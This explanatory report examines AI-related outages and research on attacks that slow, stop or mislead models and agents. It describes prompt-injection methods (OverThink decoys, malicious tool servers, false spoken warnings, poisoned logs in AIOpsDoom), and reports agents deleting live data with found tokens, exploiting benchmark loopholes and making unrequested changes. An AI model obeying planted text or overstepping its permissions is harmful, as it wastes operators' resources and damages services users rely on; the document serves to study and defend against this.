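Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they are making the safest choice. Waymo says, in an account reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sharp rise in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

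The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

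Waymo's 7,000 crossings and the authority's 1,500 stalled cars measure different things, so neither figure gives a failure rate. If each stalled car had failed at one signal, the cars would have failed at roughly one dark signal in six. But some may have stopped only because another car blocked them, and others may have stalled more than once.

#### How the requests outran the staff

Every request for confirmation was itself a kind of alarm, so Waymo didn't have to wait to learn that cars needed help. The delay was in the response. A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly such a system can clog. Suppose that on a normal day each of 800 cars asks for help once every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour. Twenty workers who can each answer 30 an hour have a capacity of 600, so cars seldom wait long. In a blackout, each moving car meets many more dark signals and asks twice an hour. Once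 a backlog has formed, the staff's capacity determines how many cars can move:

cars moving = requests answered per hour / requests per moving car per hour

This comes to 600 / 2 = 300 moving cars. The other 500 stand still, and each waits about 50 minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests per car would get 600 cars moving. The calculation doesn't account for stationary cars blocking others. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

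This weakness is similar to that of ten copies of one model. Remote confirmation works well when cars run into trouble at different times, because a small staff can serve a large fleet. The blackout gave all the cars in a large area the same reason to request confirmation at once. Their caution was probably sensible for each car, but a robotaxi that fails closed in a traffic lane reduces the road's capacity, so the caution reduced availability for other road users.

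The surge in requests from the cars overwhelmed Waymo's staff and also slowed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company, so people trying to clear the streets had to wait. City officials said one response took almost an hour. A kill switch or an emergency line is most useful when its operators have capacity that the main fault cannot use up.

Waymo eventually suspended its service. It had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company apologised at the hearing. It has updated its software so that cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", which should reduce requests to staff, and has added a way to sort problems by urgency. Fewer requests reduce the load on staff but also mean fewer human checks, so the change is safe only if those checks rarely caught mistakes.

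Outsiders can't yet judge whether the changes are enough. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it has per car, how long its cars obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without the number of remote workers per car, nobody outside the company can apply the formula above to its fleet. State regulators told Reuters that they were looking into the incident (Roy, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants them to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights.

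### "Human error, not AI"

In both of its cases, Amazon said a person had made the mistake, and critics replied that the AI had. To decide between these claims, it helps to know what the system had permission to do, whether a person approved the particular action, and whether a person or the AI chose it.

| Incident | Permissions | Approval | Who chose the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Enough to change live data during a freeze | None | The agent |
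| Cost Explorer, 2025 | The engineer's own, broader than intended | No second person; Amazon's reply doesn't say whether the engineer approved the deletion | Kiro, according to the Financial Times |
| Waymo, 2025 | Cars could cross dark signals unaided | Remote staff, when a car asked | The cars' software chose to wait; Waymo set the staffing |
| Amazon retail, 2026 | None reported for the AI tool | An engineer acted on its advice | The engineer |
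| PocketOS, 2026 | An account-wide token that the agent found | None | The agent |

The PocketOS case is the clearest, because the customer and the hosting company agree that the AI agent chose to delete the data. But people had created an overly powerful token, left it where the agent could find it and built an API that deleted data without delay. Changing any one of those decisions, or the agent's own, would have prevented the outage or made it much shorter.

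It is unclear whether an engineer approved the deletion in the Cost Explorer incident. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. If an engineer saw a request to delete the environment and agreed to it, "user error" is a fair summary. If an engineer had switched the requests off, the human error was delegating too much, and the decision to delete was still Kiro's. The Financial Times quoted a source who said that engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which points towards this second possibility. If Kiro should have asked and didn't, the product was faulty. Kiro's command log and the history of the role's settings would probably show which of these happened, but Amazon's public reply includes neither.

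Amazon's claim of human error is stronger in the retail case, because an engineer made the change. But Amazon said in the same statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that the engineer had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice. The advice was at least part of the cause, unless the engineer would have made the same change without it.

Amazon also argues that any tool, or any person, could have caused the Cost Explorer outage. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that this time an agent did. The effect on availability depends on how often each would make it. Suppose that people and agents each carry out 10,000 tasks a year under a role that wrongly allows them to delete a live environment. If people delete it by mistake once in 10,000 tasks and agents once in 1,000, people cause one outage a year and agents cause ten. On these figures, correcting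 the role is the better fix because it would prevent all eleven outages, but making the agents as careful as people would still prevent nine.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to count the changes made by agents and by people with similar permissions on similar tasks, and the outages each group caused. Its public replies don't include these figures.

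## Experiments on attacks that slow, stop or silence a model

As far as anyone has reported, no attacker caused the outages described so far, although Cloudflare's engineers spent part of their outage looking for one. Experiments better show what an attacker could do, because researchers can run the same model on the same task with and without the attack. Some of the attacks they tested make a model slow and expensive to run, while others make it refuse or stop.

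### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same length. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of the paper's examples, a 16-letter word splits into four tokens, but a single typo raises the number to seven, and every extra token requires more computation. Some chips also save work by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces few zeros cancels the saving.

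A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. "Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" considers attackers who know the model's internals, who can only send queries and time the answers, or who reuse inputs found on another model. Sponge examples often made language models use about 30 times as much energy and time as normal, while image models were less affected. In a test on Microsoft's live translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

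The server in the earlier example can handle 1,000 ordinary requests a second and receives 700. If a sponge example uses as much capacity as 30 ordinary requests, an attacker can use up the spare capacity by sending ten sponge examples a second instead of 300 ordinary requests. If clients retry, the overload could outlast the attack.

Shumailov and colleagues assumed that the service did not limit how many requests each user could send. An attacker without access to the model's internals needs many requests to find sponge examples by trial and error. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, warns that this search can take prohibitively long, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds. An attacker who can tamper with the model doesn't need to search. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes attacks that corrupt some of the training data, or change the finished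 model directly, to make the model do more work.

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues propose that designers plan for the worst-case amount of computation a model may need, rather than the average, and cap it where they can.

### Longer hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide these steps from users. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) plant a decoy problem in a web page or file that an application will read while answering someone else's question. The model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the real question as normal, but the answer takes longer and costs the application's operator more. The attacker has to be able to edit the page or file and send queries to the target model or a similar one, but doesn't need to know how either model works inside.

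The researchers tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. On one set of questions, the attack increased o1's reasoning from about 160 tokens to 7,440, a factor of 46. On another, it increased from 570 to 7,150, a factor of 13. The totals under attack were similar, and the factors differ mainly because the first set normally needs so little reasoning. The number of tokens is therefore more useful than the factor to an operator worried about capacity. At a hypothetical 100 tokens a second, 7,440 tokens take 74 seconds, by which time many programs would have timed out.

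The attack was much weaker in some combinations of model and task. For example, DeepSeek-R1 used only about a third more tokens on one reasoning task. Accuracy usually changed little, although Claude 3.7's score on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

Models don't necessarily reason longest about the problems that people find hardest. Three models used an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku, but 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps going when it can check each small step and go back. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which covers robots that read text in their surroundings, reports that text reliably slows them down only if it seems to need more reasoning.

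Models can also overthink without being attacked, so a slow answer doesn't prove an attack. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which models reasoned in redundant loops because a question lacked an essential fact.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Their results show that newer models have not become reliably resistant, but they don't show a steady decline in resistance. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, while the older Claude 3.7 used 1,700. GPT-5 also used more than the older o3-mini on one question set (about 3,600 compared with 2,200), but it used fewer on the set where o1's reasoning grew 46-fold (2,900 compared with 4,900).

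The same team hid decoys in files that coding agents read. Reasoning grew by up to 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and Claude Code's output also grew more than fourfold. The finished programs still passed every test, so a monitor that checked only those programs would have missed the extra reasoning and output.

Three commercial or open-source guardrails, which screen text for attacks, flagged none of the decoys. The researchers also had another model filter or paraphrase the retrieved text. In three of the four combinations they tried, reasoning fell to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy dropped from 60% to between 30% and 50%. In the fourth, which used filtering, reasoning was still about six times its normal length and accuracy dropped to zero.

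### Long chains of tool calls

A limit on the length of one answer also limits how much reasoning a decoy can add. But an agent that uses tools produces new text each time it calls one, so its total output can far exceed that limit. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who controls a tool server, an outside program that the agent calls for information or services. The server's messages make a series of long calls look like a required procedure, and the server returns the correct result at the end. The attacker cannot see inside the model or change the user's request.

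The researchers tested six models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Under attack, the average query used 57,000 to 90,000 tokens, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The attack worked and the agent still completed the task in 76% to 96% of queries. With an honest server, agents completed the task in 84% to 100% of queries.

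Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on other users by running a harmless workload on the same machine. The workload's speed fell by about half on average, and in the worst case from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens a second. The long chains took up memory that the machine needs for requests in progress, raising peak use from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%. A version of OverThink run in the same setting slowed the harmless workload only slightly.

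Safety models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks, and so did the agent when prompted to check its own behaviour. Such checks look for harmful or suspicious content, and a long series of valid tool calls contains none.

A tool can cause the same problem even when its output is accurate. In a test from *OverServe* (2026), an agent running on Qwen could call a tool to check whether background updates had finished. It made five tool calls in each of three runs without new updates. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and reached its 40-turn limit in every run. A busy system could presumably cause this without an attacker.

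Other attacks exploit retries. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes an attacker who intercepts an agent's tool calls and returns up to four false timeout errors per task. The tool never receives those calls, so the agent has to make them again.

#### Spread from one agent to others

Agents that read each other's messages or share a memory can pass an attack on to one another. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots, describes a study in which one attack can combine text planted in the surroundings with messages between robots. The survey lists trust between agents among the less studied weaknesses.

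How far an attack spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to. If the average is two, an attack that starts with one agent will have reached 63 after five rounds. If each makes 40 tool calls, the group makes 2,520, even though no agent has exceeded a limit of 40. If the average is one half, the attack dies out after reaching a total of about two agents. An operator who runs many agents therefore needs a limit for the whole group as well as one for each agent, and a way to cut off messages between them.

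### False warnings

An attacker can exploit a system's safeguards to make it refuse requests. Suppose a shop's AI assistant summarises product reviews, and a safety filter blocks any request that contains dangerous text. If someone posts a harmless review that the filter mistakes for dangerous, every customer who asks about that product may get a refusal. The model is working normally, but the filter's false positive forces the system into its fallback. An attacker can exploit false positives from a separate runtime monitor in the same way.

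Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested a similar attack on simulated household robots. A language model chose an action based on a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had picked up. The attacker could only add a few words to the transcript, as someone might do in practice with a hidden loudspeaker. Those words were ordinary safety warnings, which a robot should normally obey.

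The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. The table shows how often the six most effective phrases stopped the robot.

| Warnings added | Trials in which the robot stopped, by model |
|---|---|
| One | 38% to 74% |
| The same warning three times | 29% to 80% |
| Two different warnings | 66% to 97% |
| Three different warnings | 79% to 98% |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That is sensible when the warnings come from separate sensors, but here one attacker sent them all, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than agreement among copies of one model. The models were also more likely to believe in a danger that the robot's cameras couldn't check, such as a fault inside a motor, than in a visible one.

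The researchers then compared seven sets of instructions. When the baseline instructions told the models to trust what they heard, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 68% of trials on average. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable cut the rate to 12%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. Telling them to wait for at least three signals within five seconds cut the rate to 9%, but an attacker with a loudspeaker can probably play three warnings as easily as one.

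A robot that doesn't stop may still fail to do its job. When told to distrust audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials but did something other than its task in 98%, mostly by acknowledging the warning. The researchers calculated that the attack caused only part of this disruption, adding 31.5 percentage points to the rate without an attack. The same instruction worked much better on Gemini, where the total disruption rate under attack was 5%.

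Removing Qwen's safety training made little difference. The modified model stopped in 14.5% of trials across the full test, compared with 13.8% for the original. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, at least in Qwen. They recommend checks outside the model, such as verifying the speaker's voice before passing the words to the model, but they didn't test any.

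### Robots that freeze

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made simulated robots stop without warning. They attacked models that turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements, and that can also output a signal meaning "finished" or "do nothing". The researchers altered the image so that the model would produce this signal whatever the user asked. The changes were small, at most 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

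The altered images froze SpatialVLA in 73% of cases, OpenVLA in 95% and π0 in 60%. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA in 8% of cases and the other two in none. The attacker needed full access to the model's internals and the ability to alter its camera image, but didn't need to know the instruction given to the model. Wang and colleagues tested no defences.

Freezing a robot is in one respect easier than making it move wrongly. A wrong movement shifts the camera and can spoil the altered image, whereas a frozen robot's view stays the same. A frozen robot can also look as if it has finished its task or is waiting for the next one, so a monitor that checks only for errors may miss this gray failure. A watchdog timer that resets only when the robot makes progress could catch it.

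### Why a safety stop is a target

Designers make a safety stop easy to trigger because a missed emergency can kill someone, while a false alarm usually only wastes time. Anyone near a robot should be able to stop it immediately, without proving who they are. This also makes the stop easy to abuse. Liu and colleagues therefore list stopping, freezing and safety shutdowns among the robot functions that an attacker can target directly.

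Restarting a machine usually takes longer than stopping it. If staff need two minutes to check and restart a robot, 720 false alarms add up to 24 hours of lost service. Staff may also start to ignore alarms, which makes the next real emergency more dangerous. Some machines are also unsafe when they stop. In San Francisco, for example, stopped Waymo cars blocked emergency services.

Treating stop signals differently depending on how they arrive is better than making every stop harder to trigger, which would protect the service but put people near the machine at greater risk. A physical button can stop the robot unconditionally because an attacker has to be there to press it. A text warning could first slow the robot while a separate program checks the motor's temperature or looks for a person nearby. This follows the graded responses that Dai and colleagues propose, but the robot must be able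 to slow down safely, and the check must finish before a real hazard would cause harm.

### What budgets achieve

The simplest defence against runaway use is a budget on tokens, time or tool calls. Zhou and colleagues found that token caps and call limits limited how much their attack could consume but often didn't prevent it. The attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible, and the agents usually still completed their tasks.

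A token cap can also make legitimate tasks fail. In their tests, an ordinary query to Llama used about 260 tokens on one set of tasks, and an attacked query used 81,830. A cap of 10,000 tokens would reduce the worst case from 315 times normal token use to 38 times. But if 1% of an operator's legitimate tasks needed more than 10,000 tokens, they would all fail, which is ten times as many failures as a 99.9% availability target allows. If a cap of 50,000 tokens reduced the share to 0.1%, the operator would just meet the target, but each attacked query could use 192 times the normal number of tokens.

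Limits on the number of requests are poor protection against this attack because they ignore how many tokens each request uses. A user sending 60 requests a minute would normally consume 15,600 tokens in that minute, but under this attack the same number of requests would consume 4.9 million. A limit on tokens per user solves this problem when the attacker sends the requests. It works less well when the attacker has planted a decoy in a web page or runs a tool server, because the requests then come from innocent users, who use up their allowances and lose access.

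Operators can deal with this by also measuring token use for each tool and each source of text. If one tool suddenly uses a hundred times its usual number of tokens, the operator can disconnect it and leave everything else running. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest comparing each agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. Kumar and colleagues propose setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, so that a planted text can't raise it. This would probably work for simple questions, but a short question about a long contract may need a lot of reasoning.

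Time limits can waste computing power if clients keep retrying requests that were cut off. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a change can also leave the system broken, so it should reserve part of its budget for undoing the change or handing over to a person.

### From the laboratory to live services

The attacks need very different kinds of access, and this affects how easily they would carry over to a live service.

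| Study | What the attacker must control | Test setting | Likely obstacle in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Queries to the model | Laboratory models and a live translation service | Limits on computing per user |
| Kumar and colleagues | A page or file that the application reads | Commercial and open models, and coding agents | Limits on reasoning per request |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server that the agent uses | An emulated agent on one machine | Vetting of tools and limits on calls |
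| Steinberg and Gal | Words in the microphone's transcript | A simulated robot | Checks on who is speaking |
| Wang and colleagues | The camera image, with full knowledge of the model | Simulated robots | Secret models, and changing light and viewpoints |

The translation test is the most direct evidence because the researchers slowed down a real service, but it is more than five years old and the service may have changed since. Kumar and colleagues induced extra reasoning in commercial models and widely available coding agents, despite whatever protections those had. Their results show how much extra reasoning an attacked request causes, but an attacker would need a great many such requests to cause an outage at a large provider.

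If a provider answers a million questions a day, and 0.1% of them retrieve a poisoned page and so take 46 times the usual computation, the total load rises by only 4.5%, which the provider would hardly notice. A small company that runs its own model is much more exposed. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 25 simultaneous queries halved the speed of other work on a machine with eight high-end processors. A customer who pays by the token may still have a working service until their money runs out.

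The robot results are harder to apply to real-world conditions. Steinberg and Gal added text directly to the transcript, so they didn't test whether a real microphone would pick up the warnings over warehouse noise. Wang and colleagues altered digital images and note that they have not yet tested the attack in the real world.

None of the five studies in the table reports an attack by a real adversary. *Clawdrain* (2026), which examines attacks through add-on instructions for the agent OpenClaw, says earlier research provides little evidence from deployed systems about such attacks. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of papers measures only researchers' interest, not how often attacks happen.

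The lack of confirmed cases in these studies is weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because victims could easily miss them. An application that reads a decoy still gives the right answer, though it costs its owner more to run. When a robot obeys a false warning, its log shows that it obeyed a warning, but not that the warning was false. To recognise these attacks, an operator would need to record how many tokens each source of text consumes and keep the exact words the model received before it stopped.

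## Experiments with AI agents that run online services

Even without an attacker, an agent can harm the service it looks after by misreading a fault or choosing the wrong repair. Researchers test for this by setting up a small online service, breaking part of it and letting an agent try to fix it. The agent takes the place of the on-call engineer, who answers alarms at any hour and restores the service.

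### A broken service and an agent

*RIVA* (2026) describes AIOpsLab, the Microsoft Research test framework it uses for its experiments. The framework sets up an application made of many small programs, simulates its users, injects a fault and collects telemetry. In one problem, a wrong port setting stops a simulated social network from processing user mentions in new posts. Depending on the task, the agent must detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty component, diagnose the fault or repair the service.

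In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared an agent they had built, also called STRATUS, with AIOpsLab's reference agent. Both agents used the language model GPT-4o.

| Task | Problems | Reference agent | STRATUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 32 | 62.5% | 90.6% |
| Location | 28 | 46.9% | 51.2% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 38.5% | 34.6% |
| Repair | 13 | 46.2% | 69.2% |

Both agents detected faults much more often than they diagnosed them. STRATUS diagnosed one fewer problem than the reference agent but repaired three more. An agent can repair a fault without diagnosing it, because restarting a program or reversing a recent change often restores service.

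On ITBench, another 2025 benchmark that appeared much harder, the reference agent repaired 9.2% of the faults with GPT-4o, while STRATUS repaired nine of 18. But Chen and colleagues found that in eight ITBench problems the injected fault didn't return after a restart, so STRATUS could succeed by restarting the failing programs one by one. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a failing disk. If all eight problems were among the nine that STRATUS solved, only one of its successes required more than restarts.

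### Results for 2026 models

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built *SREGym* partly to close such loopholes. It has 90 problems and hides the programs that inject the faults, which agents could find and switch off in the older benchmarks. A repair counts only if the fault is gone and the service is healthy, judged by measures such as the share of user requests that succeed. The agent also submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against nine yes-or-no questions. It needs seven favourable answers to pass. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses.

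Real services always have some minor trouble unrelated to the outage, so Clark and colleagues ran each problem with and without "noise", brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. They tested STRATUS with two newer models, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each attempted every problem three times, with a limit of 30 minutes. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without noise and the second is with it.

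| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

SREGym has no separate score for detection. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, but it had little effect on repair, except for STRATUS with Sonnet, which often ran out of time.

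The agents did much worse on the 13 problems with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems from those benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the new kinds. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%, and STRATUS with Sonnet from 63.7% to 17.9%. The figures for the new problems are imprecise because each agent had only 39 runs at them. Claude Code succeeded in 11 runs without noise and 19 with it, and since noise is unlikely to help, chance probably explains much of that difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop between the old and new problems because all three agents show it.

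In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors and the databases stored on it crashed. None of the agents identified the disk as the cause in any run without noise. They blamed dropped connections, heavy use or the application's handling of errors, and none ran the standard disk checks.

The agents also struggled with metastable failures. In one case, clients waited only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retried up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power set off a retry storm. The agents usually found the bad setting behind such failures, but none connected it with the capacity limit that had made the service vulnerable. Some still restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs. In another problem, a setting made programs spend too much time clearing memory. One agent never looked at that setting, decided that a nonexistent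 network rule was delaying messages, and proposed repairs to that rule.

Newer models may do better, but a live service could be harder than the test. The largest application in the test has 40 small programs, while companies such as Netflix run thousands. Clark and colleagues themselves say that a high score is not enough to show that an agent is safe to use on a live service.

The researchers didn't give the problems to human engineers, so it is unknown whether 76% is better or worse than an on-call engineer would manage in half an hour. They write that a person would pursue several explanations at once, which is plausible but untested. The closest comparisons come from companies that use such agents to help their staff. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, cites one company that reduced diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months and another that reduced it by 25.8% across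 more than 3,000 incidents. Each company was assessing an agent it had built, and the review found no independent replication.

### What a success rate leaves out

Success rates in these tests count a run as a failure whether the agent changed nothing useful or made the outage worse, although these outcomes affect users very differently. Chen and colleagues say that agents without an undo mechanism can leave a service worse than they found it, but they don't count how often this happened.

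An agent can also repair a fault it has misdiagnosed. In runs without noise, Claude Code's repair succeeded 54% of the time even when its diagnosis was wrong. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a familiar remedy, and sometimes it kept trying repairs until one worked. STRATUS with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Each extra attempt is another change to a live service, and an engineer who reads the agent's report may prepare for the wrong problem.

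Agents also repaired things that weren't broken. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly and read later evidence as support for it. In one problem, the user-facing part of an online shop had lost a setting it needed. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected that part in any run. STRATUS noticed that another program had a low memory limit. Raising such a limit doesn't help users and leaves behind a change nobody asked for. In another problem, an agent considered the true cause, a changed database password, several times but settled on a memory shortage.

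Every SREGym problem contains a real fault, so the test can't measure how often an agent would try to repair a healthy service. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 1,000 false alarms a day. If an agent made an unnecessary change in response to 1% of them, it would make about 10 such changes a day, as many as there were harmful decisions to catch.

Benchmarks that score only outcomes can also miss how the agent achieved them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) points out that an agent can appear to perform well while breaking company policy or skipping checks. For example, an agent might get a website working again by switching off its login check, which the company would probably consider worse than the outage.

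Some evidence of harm comes from agents in daily use. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, the operator of an agent called DualLane reported 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year. An operator can't estimate expected downtime from this figure without knowing how long each error lasted and how many users it affected.

### Undoing a failed repair

STRATUS limits the damage from a bad repair by reversing it. The agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read the state of the service. A third agent makes changes, and a fourth undoes them. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and gives it a severity score:

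severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each problem matters, and a total outage has infinite severity. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is higher afterwards, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the changes can stay. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a service starts at a severity of 15, a faulty update raises it to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

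No completed attempt can leave severity higher than it was before, so no series of attempts can either. Chen and colleagues prove this under two main assumptions, that only one agent changes the service at a time and that undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly.

STRATUS, an AI agent that repairs online services, solved two of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems when it had a single attempt. It solved three when it could try again without undoing its previous changes, and nine when it could undo them and retry up to nine times. This suggests that the agent's failed repairs often left the service harder to fix, although 13 problems is a small sample. Retrying also lengthened the average run to about 13 and a half minutes, from 73 seconds with a single attempt.

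The benefit of undo is less clear with a stronger model. Clark and colleagues credit the undo mechanism for STRATUS's 78.5% repair rate on SREGym, the highest in the test. But Claude Code, which lacks it, reached 75.6% with the same model and did better than STRATUS when there was noise. The two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo. A better model may need fewer retries. Undo might still prevent serious damage in failed runs, which the repair rate doesn't measure.

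The guarantee also doesn't protect users while an attempt is under way. Chen and colleagues call the states during an attempt "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but users do. In their example, severity doubles before the undo begins, and anyone using the service then gets the worse version. Nine failed attempts could expose users to nine such periods.

The score also depends only on what the monitors measure. If an agent deletes the idle payroll server, no alert sounds and severity stays the same, so the deletion passes the check. The pointless increase in the memory limit would also pass.

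Exact restoration is often impossible. STRATUS rejects actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that undo is difficult when a change affects data inside an application or systems outside the service. For example, an agent can't take back emails telling every customer to reset their password. The assumption that only one agent changes the service is also hard to meet during a real outage, when several engineers may be working on it. Restoring the recorded state could then erase an engineer's repair, as restoring a saved file erased another writer's work in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

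### Planted evidence

The agents in these tests worked with telemetry that no one had tampered with. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the use of AI for IT operations (AIOps), shows that an outsider can supply false telemetry without breaking into any system. Many services log failed requests, including some of the text that the user sent. An attacker can send requests that are bound to fail and include a misleading explanation of the error and a supposed remedy. An agent that later reads the logs may mistake these for the real cause and the right fix.

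The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. It can offer a plausible explanation for the fault, which the agent acts on because it is trying to fix the service. Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which needs no prior knowledge of the target. The tool explores the target, finds requests that cause errors and writes the misleading text with a language model. In an example from *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, the agent replaces a piece of software with an older version that has a known security flaw.

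The SREGym results help explain why this could work. Agents that accept the first plausible anomaly are easy to mislead, because an attacker only has to make sure they find the planted one early. An undo mechanism like the one in STRATUS might not help, because the service may run well on the older software. Severity then doesn't rise, and the change stays in place until somebody exploits the flaw. An attacker who wanted an outage could instead plant a false diagnosis of a healthy database and a recommendation to disconnect it. Undo might reverse that change, but if the false diagnosis is still in the logs, the agent may make the same change again.

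Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. Most telemetry has a fixed structure, and user-written text plays only a small part in it, so a program can remove that text and keep the rest. A log entry would still show that a request failed, when, and in which component, but would no longer include the attacker's explanation. Pasquini and colleagues report that AIOpsShield reliably blocked telemetry-based attacks in their experiments without affecting the agents' normal performance.

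Cleaning the logs can hide the cause of a fault when that cause is in the user's text. In the UK air traffic failure of 2023, the key clue was a waypoint code in one airline's flight plan, and an agent that saw only cleaned logs might never have found it. An operator could keep the original text for human investigators. Cleaning also can't remove misleading signals that don't depend on text. If an attacker floods one page with real requests, the traffic measurements will be accurate, but they may still lead the agent to shut down a feature that works.

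### Should agents respond first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer alarms before people do. Companies set their alarms to sound rarely to avoid waking engineers, he writes, so they ignore weak signals of problems that later become outages. An agent could run thousands of checks, dismiss the false alarms, investigate the real ones and fix what it can. It would page an engineer only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has a financial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it.

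Hochstein replied the next day. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and expects the agents to resolve many incidents. But he doubts that an agent will simply call for help when a problem is beyond its abilities. It may try to repair the service and make things worse, so that people join late and have to untangle both the original fault and the agent's changes. They might even have to work against an agent that keeps trying to repair the service. He argues that a controller must be complex to handle many different situations, but that this complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to understand.

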